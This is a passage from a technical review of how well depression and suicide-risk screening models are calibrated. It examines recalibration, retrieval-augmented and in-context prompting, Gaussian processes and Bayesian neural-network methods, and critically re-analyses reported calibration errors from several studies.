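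Change over time is a weaker explanation. The test assessments covered only about the last eight days of the study, and suicidal ideation was nearly as common in them as in the training data (34% versus 37%). A change in how common ideation was would mainly affect the intercept. Neither repeated measures nor a few days' change is likely to make the slope five times as steep.

The reported figures make more sense if the slope came from a regression on the probabilities instead of their log-odds. The table shows what a slope of 4.89 and an intercept of −2.24 imply in each case.

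| Model's prediction | Actual rate, if the regression used log-odds | Actual rate, if it used probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | under 0.1% | 15% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 32% |
| 50% | 10% | 55% |
| 70% | 87% | 77% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 90% |

If the regression used log-odds, the model's average prediction would have to be well above 50%, although only 34% of assessments were positive. Its Brier score would also be above 0.2, but the reported score was 0.147. Finally, only 0.2% of assessments with a prediction of 30% would actually be positive, whereas Jacobucci and colleagues describe the low predictions as only slightly too high.

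If the regression used probabilities, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a slope of at least 4, not 1, because log-odds rise by at least 4 for each unit of probability. A slope of 4.89 would then be unremarkable, and Platt scaling would have changed little because the probabilities needed little correction.

The results for single screenshots support this interpretation. Their slope was 1.90, which on this scale means overconfidence, and their Brier score of 0.258 was worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. If this interpretation is right, averaging improved calibration. The high predictions were probably still somewhat too low, as the study's calibration plot indicates, but the results are weak evidence that Platt scaling cannot correct underconfident probabilities.

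The model ranked people outside its training data no better than chance, so recalibration could not have made it useful for screening new patients.

### An interview study with a calibration error of 0.04

*Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* reports a calibration error of 0.04 after recalibration, measured on the 47 interviews in the DAIC-WOZ test set. The classifier takes a weighted average of three models' outputs and then recalibrates it with logistic regression. One model uses the interview's audio, another uses its transcript, and the third uses a table of speech and language measurements.

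If 47 people were divided into five bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier with a typical confidence of 75% would have an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.11 by chance. The reported ECE of 0.04 therefore cannot show that this classifier is unusually well calibrated. The main text doesn't give the number of bins or identify the interviews used to fit the logistic regression. It also doesn't give the ECE before recalibration, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

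The low average error also hides a large difference between men and women. Going by the reported rates, the classifier flagged all seven men with depression in the test set but only one of the seven women with depression. These groups are very small. But if the classifier does understate women's risk, recalibrating the score alone cannot fix it, because a man and a woman with the same score would still get the same probability.

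## Does adding retrieved text or examples to the prompt improve calibration?

Retrieval sometimes improves calibration, but not reliably. On general classification tasks, recent models were usually better calibrated when given labelled examples similar to the new case than when given random ones, although most remained poorly calibrated. Adding unrelated documents to the prompt made some older models badly overconfident on medical questions. Saidi and Almulla report a very low calibration error for a depression-screening system that retrieves symptom definitions, but they tested it on too few people to show that retrieval helped.

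### Labelled cases and reference text

Suppose a language model has to use an interview to estimate the probability that a woman is depressed. Software can add two kinds of retrieved material to the prompt.

Software can add labelled interviews to the prompt as examples. It converts the transcript of the person being screened into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares that list with the lists for stored interviews, and copies the closest interviews into the prompt with their labels. The model then uses these examples to assess the new transcript without further training, which is called in-context learning. The examples can change the estimated probability of depression by showing the model which answers are allowed, what depressed and healthy people tend to say, and how common depression is.

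The other kind is reference text, such as definitions of symptoms. The software matches each passage of her transcript to the closest definitions and adds those to the prompt. A definition of sleep disturbance might lead the model to count "I'm up at four every morning" as a symptom. But the definition contains no information about her, or about how many people like her are depressed, so it should change her probability only by changing how the model interprets her words. A prompt full of symptoms might also raise the probability for everyone, as the mention of brain scans did in Vu and Balloccu's study.

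### Balanced and near-identical examples

If the software always retrieves five depressed people and five healthy ones, half the people in the prompt are depressed. A model that treats this as the prevalence will overstate the risk wherever depression is less common. By Bayes' rule,

odds of depression = odds implied by the prevalence × strength of the evidence

Suppose a depressed person is twice as likely as a healthy one to give the woman's answers. At a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed, her odds of depression are 1/9 × 2, or a probability of 18%. With the 50% prevalence implied by the balanced prompt, they are 1 × 2, or 67%. The balanced prompt therefore multiplies her odds, and every other patient's, by nine. Correcting the intercept would undo this, but temperature scaling would not.

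Real models probably move only part of the way towards the rate in the prompt. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) added one labelled example at a time to a fixed prompt and estimated how far the model then favoured the positive class overall. Among positive examples, the more unexpected the label was to the model, the further the model moved towards the positive class. Unexpected negative labels moved it the other way. The models also tended to lean away from the last label in the prompt, although earlier researchers had found a preference for it. The order of the examples can therefore matter as well as the balance of labels. Tan and colleagues use "calibration" to mean removing these biases, and they judge their method by accuracy, so their results do not show whether the corrected probabilities match observed frequencies.

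Near-identical examples in the prompt could make a model overconfident. If one similar interviewee who is depressed doubles a patient's odds of depression, her probability rises from a prevalence of 30% to 46%. Five such interviewees would raise it to 93% if each provided independent evidence. But if all five said nearly the same things, the last four add little evidence, and her probability should stay closer to 46%. A model that counts them separately will be far too confident. Similarity search makes this more likely because it selects cases that resemble the patient and therefore often resemble one another.

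*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest test of this. It used LLaMA-7B, an early open model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With eight different examples in the prompt, accuracy was 95% and ECE was 0.064. With one example and its label repeated to fill the same space, accuracy was 82% and ECE was 0.111. Repeating the example made both accuracy and calibration worse, though not necessarily by making the model overconfident.

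### From no examples to one

The main experiment in the 2023 study used a larger model, LLaMA-30B, on eight tasks. Adding one example raised accuracy on all eight and ECE on six. The table shows five of them.

| Task | ECE with 0, 1 and 8 examples | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.083, 0.163, 0.080 | 61%, 93%, 96% |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 0.023, 0.051, 0.058 | 67%, 74%, 75% |
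| Whether one text implies another (CB) | 0.069, 0.312, 0.181 | 50%, 70%, 80% |
| Common-sense questions | 0.048, 0.232, 0.289 | 36%, 59%, 65% |
| Topic of news stories | 0.261, 0.043, 0.047 | 37%, 83%, 86% |

With one example in the prompt, the model's calibration error on the film reviews was mostly underconfidence. Only 7% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.07 of the ECE of 0.163, and the rest must be underconfidence. The model had become much more accurate, but its confidence had not risen to match. On the common-sense questions, where the model wrote an explanation before answering, it was consistently overconfident.

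Part of the change probably comes from the answer format. Without examples, average confidence on the news stories was only 21%. If the probabilities of the four topics added up to 100%, the most likely topic would have at least 25%, so much of the probability was evidently going to words that were not valid answers. One example raised average confidence to 82%. Dividing by the total probability of the permitted answers removes this problem without any examples, so the change from zero examples to one may be smaller in a screening tool that does this.

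Zhang and colleagues also tried to recalibrate a similar model, LLaMA-2-7B. Temperature scaling helped little. They cut average ECE on the film reviews from 0.099 to 0.010 with another method, which fits a function to the scores, sorts the results into ten groups and gives every case in a group the same value. This method needs labelled cases beyond those in the prompt, and it creates many tied scores, which can reduce discrimination.

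### Similar examples and random examples

In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) compared two ways of choosing the examples. They gave four models either random labelled examples or the ones closest in meaning to the new case, on tasks that included detecting toxic comments, recognising what a user wants and answering medical exam questions. The table gives the average smooth ECE of the models' confidence, over four tasks for Gemini and eight for the others. The last column shows the effect of CalibFormer, a correction that Dhar and colleagues developed.

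| Model | Random examples | Similar examples | Similar examples, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.257 | 0.183 | 0.061 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.052 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.102 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.083 | 0.049 |

Similar examples gave a lower average error for every model, and a lower error in 22 of the 28 combinations of model and task. All four models improved on the medical exam questions, with Gemma's error falling from 0.288 to 0.247 and Qwen's from 0.060 to 0.044. The clearest exception was a task that involved spotting statements in product reviews about things that had not happened. Three of the four models did worse on it, and Gemma's error rose from 0.142 to 0.189.

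These results give little support to the fear that similar examples generally make a model overconfident. One likely reason is that similar examples help an overconfident model give more correct answers, which brings its accuracy closer to its confidence. Dhar and colleagues found a similar effect when they varied the number of examples in the prompt. Accuracy usually rose as they added examples, but calibration error fell only slightly. None of the tasks involved mental health, and retrieved interviews may resemble one another more than product reviews do.

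CalibFormer is a small neural network that corrects a model's confidence using the labelled examples already in the prompt. If the prompt contains 20 labelled interviews, the model can predict the label of the fifth after reading the first four, the sixth after reading five, and so on. Comparing these predictions with the true labels shows how far to trust the model's confidence on this prompt. CalibFormer takes the predictions and true labels as input and outputs a corrected confidence for the new case. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three other models and ten other tasks, so a user does not have to train it again.

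Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, fits a temperature to the same record. With similar examples, it reduced Phi's average error from 0.183 to 0.084 and Gemma's from 0.180 to 0.070. Temperature scaling did much better here than in the 2023 result, although the models, tasks and measures all differ.

Neither correction is ready to use for screening. CalibFormer's input includes the model's top two probabilities and whether earlier predictions were right, but not which label the model chose. It therefore cannot learn that "depressed" predictions are wrong more often than "not depressed" ones, and its confidence could be well calibrated even if every predicted probability of depression were too high. A balanced prompt makes this worse, because the model's record on those examples reflects a group in which half the people are depressed.

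### Helpful and unrelated documents

In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of reference text on calibration, using medical exam questions. They put either an explanation that supported the right answer or three explanations from unrelated questions in the prompt, rather than running a real search. These conditions simulate retrieval that works perfectly and retrieval that fails completely.

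The table covers three of the nine models tested on 2,206 MedMCQA questions, with the retrieved documents placed before each question. Average confidence is calculated from the published averages for right and wrong answers. Calibration error is a version of ECE with equal-count bins.

| Model | Documents | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 63% | 60% | 0.040 |
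| | Supporting the answer | 81% | 90% | 0.094 |
| | Unrelated | 66% | 46% | 0.204 |
| Llama2-70B | None | 40% | 38% | 0.022 |
| | Supporting the answer | 50% | 73% | 0.224 |
| | Unrelated | 39% | 32% | 0.072 |
| Phi-3.5 | None | 57% | 52% | 0.056 |
| | Supporting the answer | 96% | 86% | 0.098 |
| | Unrelated | 85% | 52% | 0.337 |

Qwen, Llama2 and Phi were all better calibrated without documents in the prompt. Supporting documents made Qwen and Llama2 underconfident, because accuracy rose faster than confidence. Unrelated documents lowered Qwen's accuracy by 15 points while its confidence rose slightly. Phi became much more confident whatever the documents contained.

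Ozaki and colleagues conclude that supporting documents improved calibration in the Qwen and Phi models. In their results on these questions, however, only one of those models improved, the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, whose calibration error fell from 0.121 to 0.086. Calibration can also improve while accuracy gets worse. With supporting documents, Llama3.1-70B's calibration error fell from 0.196 to 0.115, but its accuracy fell from 59% to 21%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

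These models are old, and newer ones may handle irrelevant text better. The problem still applies to symptom definitions, because a search that always returns the five closest definitions will do so even when a passage describes no symptom. Unlike Ozaki and colleagues' supporting documents, even a well-chosen definition never contains the answer.

### Questionnaires as search queries

Retrieval can also pick out parts of the patient's own writing. Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025) used depression questionnaires to search people's Reddit histories in *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?* For each questionnaire item, the software finds the posts closest in meaning to its wording, and a language model scores the item from those posts. The total score determines whether the person is classified as depressed.

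They compared this with simply asking GPT-4o-mini whether each user was depressed. The data covered 52 users with signs of depression and 349 controls. The last column is calculated from the published precision (positive predictive value) and recall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | People flagged, of 401 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.45 | about 120 |
| PHQ-9 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.55 | about 34 |
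| Beck Depression Inventory | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 | about 94 |
| Three questionnaires combined | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.60 | about 68 |

The questionnaires improved accuracy, mainly by reducing false alarms. The main results don't measure calibration, because the method produces symptom scores and labels instead of probabilities. The number of people flagged differed almost threefold between the PHQ-9 and the Beck inventory, so probabilities based on each questionnaire's total score would need separate recalibration.

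Retrieval does not always improve accuracy either. In *Developing AI for Mental Health*, a master's thesis on posts from X, Mashayekhi (2025) found that reference documents alone helped a model detect suicidal posts but made it worse at detecting depression. Adding labelled examples as well improved results on every task. These gains were in F1 and error rates, which do not measure calibration.

### How R-GCRED works

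The most detailed figures on retrieval and calibration in depression screening come from Saidi and Almulla's R-GCRED system. It retrieves reference text, and its language model never outputs a probability.

The software splits a participant's side of a DAIC-WOZ interview into segments and retrieves the five closest symptom definitions for each one. GPT-4.1 receives the segment and the five definitions. For each symptom, it reports whether the segment is evidence for it, against it or neither, rates the intensity from 0 to 2, and quotes the words it relied on. A checking step then discards evidence that the quoted text does not support. Three mental-health experts, one of them a co-author, gave 120 pieces of evidence an overall rating of 4.04 out of 5. The lowest rating, 3.84, was for the direction and intensity of the evidence, both of which affect the final probability.

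Next, the software summarises the evidence for each symptom, for example by how often it appears and how intense it is on average. A small neural network turns these summaries into a class probability and an estimated PHQ-8 score. Temperature scaling then adjusts the probability. Retrieval can therefore improve calibration only indirectly, by giving the network better evidence.

Saidi and Almulla tested the complete system, versions with one part missing, and several other models.

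| Version | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted directly | 0.121 | 0.83 |
| R-GCRED without temperature scaling | 0.102 | 0.89 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.092 | 0.80 |
| MentalRoBERTa, trained on mental-health text | 0.078 | 0.86 |
| R-GCRED without the evidence check | 0.071 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 with structured extraction, no retrieval | 0.067 | 0.86 |
| R-GCRED without retrieval | 0.061 | 0.84 |
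| R-GCRED without the severity score | 0.054 | 0.86 |
| R-GCRED, complete | 0.038 | 0.89 |

At face value, temperature scaling reduced ECE by 0.064 and retrieval by 0.023 to 0.029. Most of the improvement over direct prompting came with the structured-extraction version. That version changed several things at once, including replacing GPT-4.1's own answer with that of a network trained on labelled interviews, so the drop from 0.121 to 0.067 cannot be credited to extraction alone. The directly prompted model also had a Brier score of 0.205, hardly better than the 0.21 from predicting the prevalence for everyone.

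### Is an ECE of 0.038 believable?

An ECE of 0.038 is lower than a perfectly calibrated classifier would normally get on so few people. Saidi and Almulla tested on five cross-validation folds of 37 or 38 people each and describe their results as averages over the folds. The paper does not give the number of bins, but in a fold that small, a perfectly calibrated classifier with R-GCRED's Brier score of 0.141 would get an ECE by chance of about 0.15 with ten bins, 0.11 with five, and 0.05 with one. If they instead pooled all 189 people before calculating ECE, the chance level would be roughly 0.07 with ten bins and 0.05 with five.

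The temperature is also uncertain, because Saidi and Almulla fitted it on only 20 people per fold, six of them depressed. Suppose the network is 80% confident about everyone and is right 80% of the time. Temperature scaling would then reset its confidence to the share of those 20 people it classified correctly. It would get 16 right on average, but anything from 14 to 18 is common, so a correct confidence of 80% could easily become 70% or 90%. After adding sampling error in the test fold, the average gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 0.09, even with a single bin. The reported ECE is less than half that. Saidi and Almulla also used the same 20 people to make other choices about the model, such as when to stop training.

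The evidence that retrieval helped is even weaker. The two versions without retrieval appear to be the same system, yet one has an ECE of 0.067 and an AUC of 0.86, and the other has an ECE of 0.061 and an AUC of 0.84. With 189 people and five bins, the ECE of a calibrated classifier would typically vary by nearly 0.02 between samples, and refitting the temperature on 20 people adds more variation. The improvement in ECE with retrieval, 0.023 to 0.029, is not clearly larger than this variation. Saidi and Almulla describe a bootstrap method for calculating confidence intervals, including for ECE, but report none.

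It is also unclear whether three of the results tables contain measurements or projections, because their captions begin with "Expected". These tables cover structured extraction, the evidence check, and the replacement of GPT-4.1 with other language models. The text describes all three as experiments, so the word may be left over from an earlier draft. The table with other language models gives ECEs of 0.052 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.043 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.041 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but these differences are far too small to rank the models on this sample. The ablation table, which gives an ECE of 0.061 without retrieval and 0.102 without temperature scaling, does not have "Expected" in its caption.

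The comparison with other models may also be uneven. Without temperature scaling, R-GCRED had a much better AUC than BERT but a worse ECE (0.102 versus 0.092). Saidi and Almulla label only R-GCRED as calibrated. If they did not recalibrate the other models, R-GCRED's advantage may come from temperature scaling, which might have helped BERT just as much.

Two further details make it unclear what the 0.038 measures. Saidi and Almulla calculate ECE from confidence, so it could miss a general tendency to overstate risk. They also describe a later step that combines the calibrated probability with a score based on the symptom evidence. This step can undo the calibration, and they do not say whether they calculated ECE before or after it.

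They also ran R-GCRED on the posts of 909 Reddit users, 102 of them in the depression group. This dataset was better for this test because chance-level ECE with five bins would have been only about 0.02, but they report only the AUC for it.

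## How do Gaussian processes and other Bayesian classifiers estimate confidence?

Bayesian classifiers aim to produce sensible probabilities from the start, whereas recalibration adjusts them after training. They do this by averaging the predictions of many models that fit the training cases, instead of relying on one. If some of these models give a patient a 95% probability of depression and others give her 35%, the average falls in between. Averaging usually reduces overconfidence, but the result is calibrated only if the classifier's assumptions suit the patients. On the DAIC-WOZ interviews, Wu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.302 for Monte Carlo dropout, a popular Bayesian method, and 0.312 for an ordinary neural network.

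### A Gaussian process in four steps

A Gaussian process classifier predicts by comparing each patient with its training cases, so patients who resemble the depressed cases get higher probabilities of depression. Suppose a researcher has reduced each interview to one number, x, such as the share of words that express sadness.

A Gaussian process classifier assumes that every patient has a hidden score, f, which can be any number. The higher the score, the more likely the patient is to be depressed. The training labels provide only indirect evidence about f.

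The second step is the kernel, a formula for how closely two patients' hidden scores go together. Before training, the model assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The most common kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), sets the covariance of two scores at

k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s² is the variance of the scores. The length scale, ℓ, determines how different two patients can be before their scores become unrelated. The correlation between two scores is 0.61 for patients one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. With several features, the squared differences add up.

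Third, a link function turns the score f into a probability. The probit link uses Φ(f), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below f. A score of 0 gives 50%, 1.5 gives 93% and −1.5 gives 7%.

The last step is averaging. After training, the model describes a new patient's score by a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, where v measures how much the training data leave uncertain. Averaging Φ(f) over that distribution gives

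p = Φ(m / √(1 + v))

The formula follows from the probit link, which is equivalent to assuming that a person is depressed if her score plus random noise with a variance of 1 is above zero. The score has a variance of v, so the total variance is 1 + v.

With m = 1.5, the class probability is 93% at v = 0, 86% at v = 1 and 77% at v = 3. Greater uncertainty (a larger v) moves the probability towards 50% but never past it, so it cannot change the label at a cut-off of 50%. It can change who is referred when the threshold is lower. For example, a patient with m = −1.5 has a probability of 7% at v = 0 and 23% at v = 3, so a clinic with a 10% threshold would refer her only at v = 3.

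The next table describes a model with s² = 4 after training on a single patient, who was depressed.

| New patient's distance from the training case | Correlation of scores | m | v | Probability of depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.96 | 80% |
| One length scale | 0.61 | 0.87 | 3.25 | 66% |
| Two length scales | 0.14 | 0.19 | 3.96 | 53% |
| Three length scales | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.00 | 50% |

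Even a patient with identical features gets a probability of only 80%, because one case is weak evidence. If many labelled patients had similar features, v would shrink and the probability would approach the rate of depression among them.

### Approximations and kernel settings

Software usually cannot calculate m and v exactly, because the labels are yes or no. The label "depressed" makes very negative scores unlikely but hardly affects high ones, so the distribution of the hidden score becomes lopsided. Three common methods approximate it with a normal distribution.

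The Laplace approximation centres the normal distribution on the most probable score and sets its width from the curvature at that peak. It is fast, but the peak of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. In the one-patient example, the peak is at 1.06 and the mean is 1.43, so the approximation would give an identical patient a probability of 74% instead of 80%.

Expectation propagation works through the labels one at a time, calculating how each one changes the mean and variance of the scores and adjusting the normal distribution to match. It repeats this over all the labels until the distribution stops changing. In the example it gives 80%. It is usually the most accurate of the three methods, but it is slower and sometimes does not converge.

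Variational methods search for the normal distribution that maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the training labels. They work on large datasets but tend to underestimate the variance, which makes the probabilities too extreme. Two researchers using the same kernel and the same patients can therefore report different confidence if they use different approximation methods.

Practitioners usually choose the length scale and variance that give the training labels the highest probability, averaged over all possible hidden scores. Suppose two patients with similar features are both depressed. With s² = 4, the model gives that pair of labels a probability of 25% if the length scale is so short that their scores are unrelated, and almost 40% if it is so long that their scores are nearly equal. If only the first patient is depressed, the corresponding probabilities are 25% and 10%.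 This method therefore selects a long length scale when similar patients tend to share a label, and a short one when they don't.

Most software then treats the best values as certain. In a set of about 100 interviews, several length scales may fit the labels almost equally well, and using only one of them can make the classifier overconfident.

### When the probabilities are calibrated

If the kernel, link and prior mean correctly described how depression risk varies with the features, each class probability would be the true probability given the training data, so the probabilities would be calibrated on average. Real data never satisfy these assumptions exactly. The kernel may be too smooth, or the features may capture the wrong kind of similarity. For example, two veterans' interviews might look alike because both men talked about the army, although only one of them is depressed. Thousands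 of labelled cases would largely correct such errors, but with 100 the probabilities depend heavily on the assumptions.

Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested a Gaussian process on artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. Each case had two features, and the training sets had between 250 and 10,000 cases. The Gaussian process was reasonably well calibrated where training cases were plentiful. At the edges of the data, where one class was far more common than the other, it gave probabilities too close to 50%.

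In a Gaussian process classifier, the hidden score for a case far from all the training cases returns to its prior mean. If that mean is zero, the predicted probability is 50%, whatever the prevalence. In a population where 10% of people are depressed, a patient unlike anyone in the training data would appear to have five times the average risk, and a clinic with a threshold of 10% or 25% would refer her. She might be unusual only because she has a strong accent or the recording is poor. It may still be sensible for a clinician to see her, but the 50% is not a calibrated estimate of her risk.

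A clinic also can't tell from the probability alone why it is 50%. The training data might include many similar patients, half of them depressed, or no similar patients at all. The mean m is 0 in both cases, but v is small in the first and large in the second, so the clinic would need to see v as well.

A researcher can instead set the prior mean to match the prevalence, but has to account for uncertainty in the score. Under the probit link, a probability of 10% corresponds to a score of −1.28. If the prior mean is −1.28 and s² = 4, a patient far from the data gets Φ(−1.28/√5), or 28%, because averaging over the uncertainty moves the probability towards 50%. The prior mean has to be −2.87 to give her 10%.

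A Gaussian process can also fail to become uncertain far from its training data. If the labels appear unrelated to the features, the best-fitting s² is close to zero, so every patient's score is close to the prior mean, even for patients unlike any in the training data. This probably explains why the Gaussian process no longer showed high uncertainty for distant cases in a further test by Grefsrud and colleagues, where the two classes had identical features. In their main experiment, its uncertainty about distant cases also fell as they added training data, because the fitted s² shrank.

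### Small samples and text embeddings

Gaussian processes suit small datasets in some ways. Exact computation time grows with the cube of the number of cases, but this is manageable with 100 interviews. Averaging predictions over many plausible functions also helps prevent extreme predictions based on a handful of labels.

Text embeddings are harder to use because they describe each interview with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Kang and colleagues used RoBERTa embeddings, which have 1,024 numbers each. Suppose these numbers were independent and each had a variance of 1. The squared distance between two randomly chosen people would average 2,048, with a standard deviation of only about 90, so nearly all pairs of people would be about equally far apart.

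With a length scale of 1, the correlation between any two patients' scores would be practically zero, so the classifier would treat every new patient as unlike all the training cases and assign a probability of 50%. With a length scale of 32, the correlation would be between 0.35 and 0.38 for about two-thirds of pairs. Each new patient would then resemble all the training patients almost equally, so everyone would get roughly the same probability.

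Real embeddings are less extreme than this because many of their numbers are correlated. But an RBF kernel would still usually work better if the embeddings were first compressed to a few features. Giving each number its own length scale would let the classifier ignore irrelevant ones, but about 100 labels are far too few to fit 1,024 length scales. Another option is to use different features, as SpeechT-RAG did by applying its Gaussian process to speech timing.

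### Forecasting suicide-related events

*Latent Similarity Gaussian Processes* (Yacoby, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a Gaussian process can share information between patients when studying suicide risk. It analysed 76,798 smartphone surveys from 497 adults and adolescents who had come to two Boston-area hospitals with suicidal thoughts or recent suicidal behaviour. For three months, the researchers asked them six times a day about their mood and suicidal thoughts.

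The model estimates the probability of a suicide-related event in the week after each survey. Such an event is either self-injury with some intent to die or a hospital visit to prevent a suicide attempt. About 4% of surveys preceded one, and 82% of participants had none during the study.

The kernel multiplies the similarity of two surveys by the similarity of the two patients who answered them. It compares surveys on 35 features and patients on one or two hidden numbers that the model fits for each person. The model pools everyone's data if all patients count as identical, and uses only each patient's own surveys if they count as entirely different. The prior mean starts at the log-odds of the prevalence in the training data, rather than at a risk of 50%, and is then adjusted during training.

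Yacoby and colleagues also found a flaw in the standard variational method for fitting such a model. The method treats uncertainty about the patients' hidden numbers as independent of uncertainty about the scores. They proved that this assumption adds a penalty that disappears only if all patients are alike. Removing the penalty improved log-likelihood per patient by more than two standard errors but did not clearly improve the ranking of each patient's surveys by risk.

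The evidence on calibration is limited because Yacoby and colleagues assessed it only with log-likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed. By that measure, giving everyone the training prevalence and ignoring the surveys was one of the best methods. Their Gaussian process ranked each patient's surveys better than all the other types of model did, as measured by average precision (precision averaged over the possible thresholds). The gain was largest for patients whose first event during the study came in the test period. Average precision requires at least one event per patient, so these comparisons used at most 51 patients, and only 30 when the test period was shortest.

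Yacoby and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood is a poor metric for choosing between models when events are rare, so they used average precision instead. But log loss is strictly proper, so calibrated probabilities that distinguish high-risk from low-risk weeks must have a better expected log loss than a constant prediction. If the Gaussian process barely improves on the constant, either its discrimination adds little across the whole group or miscalibration cancels much of the benefit. A calibration plot would help to show which. The model's ranking might be enough for a clinic deciding when to phone a patient, but a clinic that refers everyone with a predicted risk above 8% also needs calibrated probabilities.

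### Judging a language model's answers

A Gaussian process can also estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate form of sampling agreement. The method samples several answers to the same question from a model and uses a separate language model to turn each answer into an embedding. The method then calculates the similarity of every pair of answers and summarises the resulting table by its eigenvalues, one number per answer.

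Suppose a language model answers "In which city is this monument?" ten times, and seven answers mean Paris, two mean Las Vegas and one means Tokyo. With perfect embeddings, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are then 7, 2, 1 and seven zeros, so they show how many meanings there are and how many answers share each one. A Gaussian process trained on questions with known answers converts these eigenvalues into a probability that the model's answers are correct.

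The Gaussian process takes only ten numbers as input, which avoids the problem of measuring distances between long embeddings. Hoche and colleagues report that their method had the best average ECE and best average discrimination across six models and eight datasets of text and image questions. It still worked well with only 200 labelled examples.

Like CalibFormer, the Gaussian process cannot correct for a language model that overdiagnoses depression, and better embeddings would not fix this. If the model answers "Yes" 14 times and "No" six times, the eigenvalues are the same as for 14 "No" answers and six "Yes" answers, so the Gaussian process assigns the same confidence in both cases.

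### Dropout, ensembles and Dirichlet outputs

A neural network has too many weights for exact Bayesian averaging. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) lists many approximations, including the Laplace method, variational methods, and expectation propagation. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary network with four alternatives.

Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off a random selection of units each time, and averages the results. Wu and colleagues switched off 30% of units and ran the network 50 times per interview. If three runs gave a patient probabilities of 90%, 60% and 81%, the average would be 77%. The method is easy to add to an existing network, but researchers often choose the dropout rate without fitting it to the training data. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial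 Systems* points out that a credible Bayesian approximation should depend on the training data, and suggests that dropout may be more accurately described as averaging a collection of networks.

Bayes by backprop, a variational method, replaces each weight in the network with a normal distribution, and training adjusts the distribution's mean and width. Wu and colleagues drew 50 sets of weights from these distributions and averaged the 50 predictions.

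An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, here five, trained from different random seeds. Training takes about five times as long as for one network, but classifying each interview takes only five runs. Like other averaged forecasts, an ensemble's predictions can be underconfident if its individual networks are already well calibrated.

The fourth method, Wu and colleagues' own, needs only one network and one run. The network outputs two positive numbers, α₁ for "depressed" and α₂ for "not depressed", which work like counts of evidence. They define a Dirichlet distribution over the possible class probabilities, with an average of

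p = α₁ / (α₁ + α₂)

If a classifier outputs 6 and 2 for one patient and 60 and 20 for another, both patients have an average probability of 75% for the first class. The larger numbers represent more evidence, so the standard deviation of the class probability is 5 percentage points for the second patient, compared with 14 for the first. But Wu and colleagues calculate confidence from the average probability alone, so both patients would get a confidence of 75%.

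The ordinary network is trained to minimise log loss, whereas the Dirichlet network is trained to minimise the squared error of the average probability (in effect, the Brier score) plus the variance of the distribution and a further penalty for error. Any improvement in calibration could therefore come from the different loss rather than from the Dirichlet distribution.

### The comparison on clinical interviews

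Wu and colleagues tested all five methods on detecting depression in DAIC-WOZ and Alzheimer's disease in ADReSS, a set of recordings in which 156 people, half of them with the disease, describe a picture. Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, with a word error rate of about 20% on DAIC-WOZ and 33% on ADReSS. BERT converted the transcripts to embeddings, which a small network used to classify each person.

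The table shows results for Alzheimer's disease before and after recalibration with a piecewise-linear map. Each value is an average over five training runs.

| Method | ECE before recalibration | ECE after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.229 | 0.207 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.216 | 0.195 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.173 | 0.153 |
| Dirichlet outputs | 0.163 | 0.137 |

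The ensemble and the Dirichlet network were clearly better than the other three. With 48 people in the test set and five occupied bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier of similar accuracy would have an ECE of about 0.10 by chance, which is not much lower than the Dirichlet network's 0.137 after recalibration.

For depression, recalibration reduced the ordinary network's ECE from 0.312 to 0.217 and Monte Carlo dropout's from 0.302 to 0.252. Recalibrating the ordinary network therefore lowered ECE much more than switching to dropout did. The Dirichlet network again had the lowest ECE, both before and after recalibration.

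The ordinary network's ECE of 0.312 is very high for this task. The network classified 71% of the interviews correctly, so 100% confidence in every classification would have given an ECE of about 0.29. It was less overconfident than that, because its log loss was only 29% worse than the log loss from assigning the same confidence to every interview. Part of the 0.312 probably comes from chance gaps in bins with few people.

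Dropout looks better than the ordinary network on log loss. Without recalibration, its log loss was 12% worse than that of a constant confidence, while the ordinary network's was 29% worse. After recalibration, dropout was 10% better than the constant and the ordinary network was 5% better. Averaging over 50 runs may have made the most confident mistakes less confident while barely changing the typical gap between confidence and accuracy.

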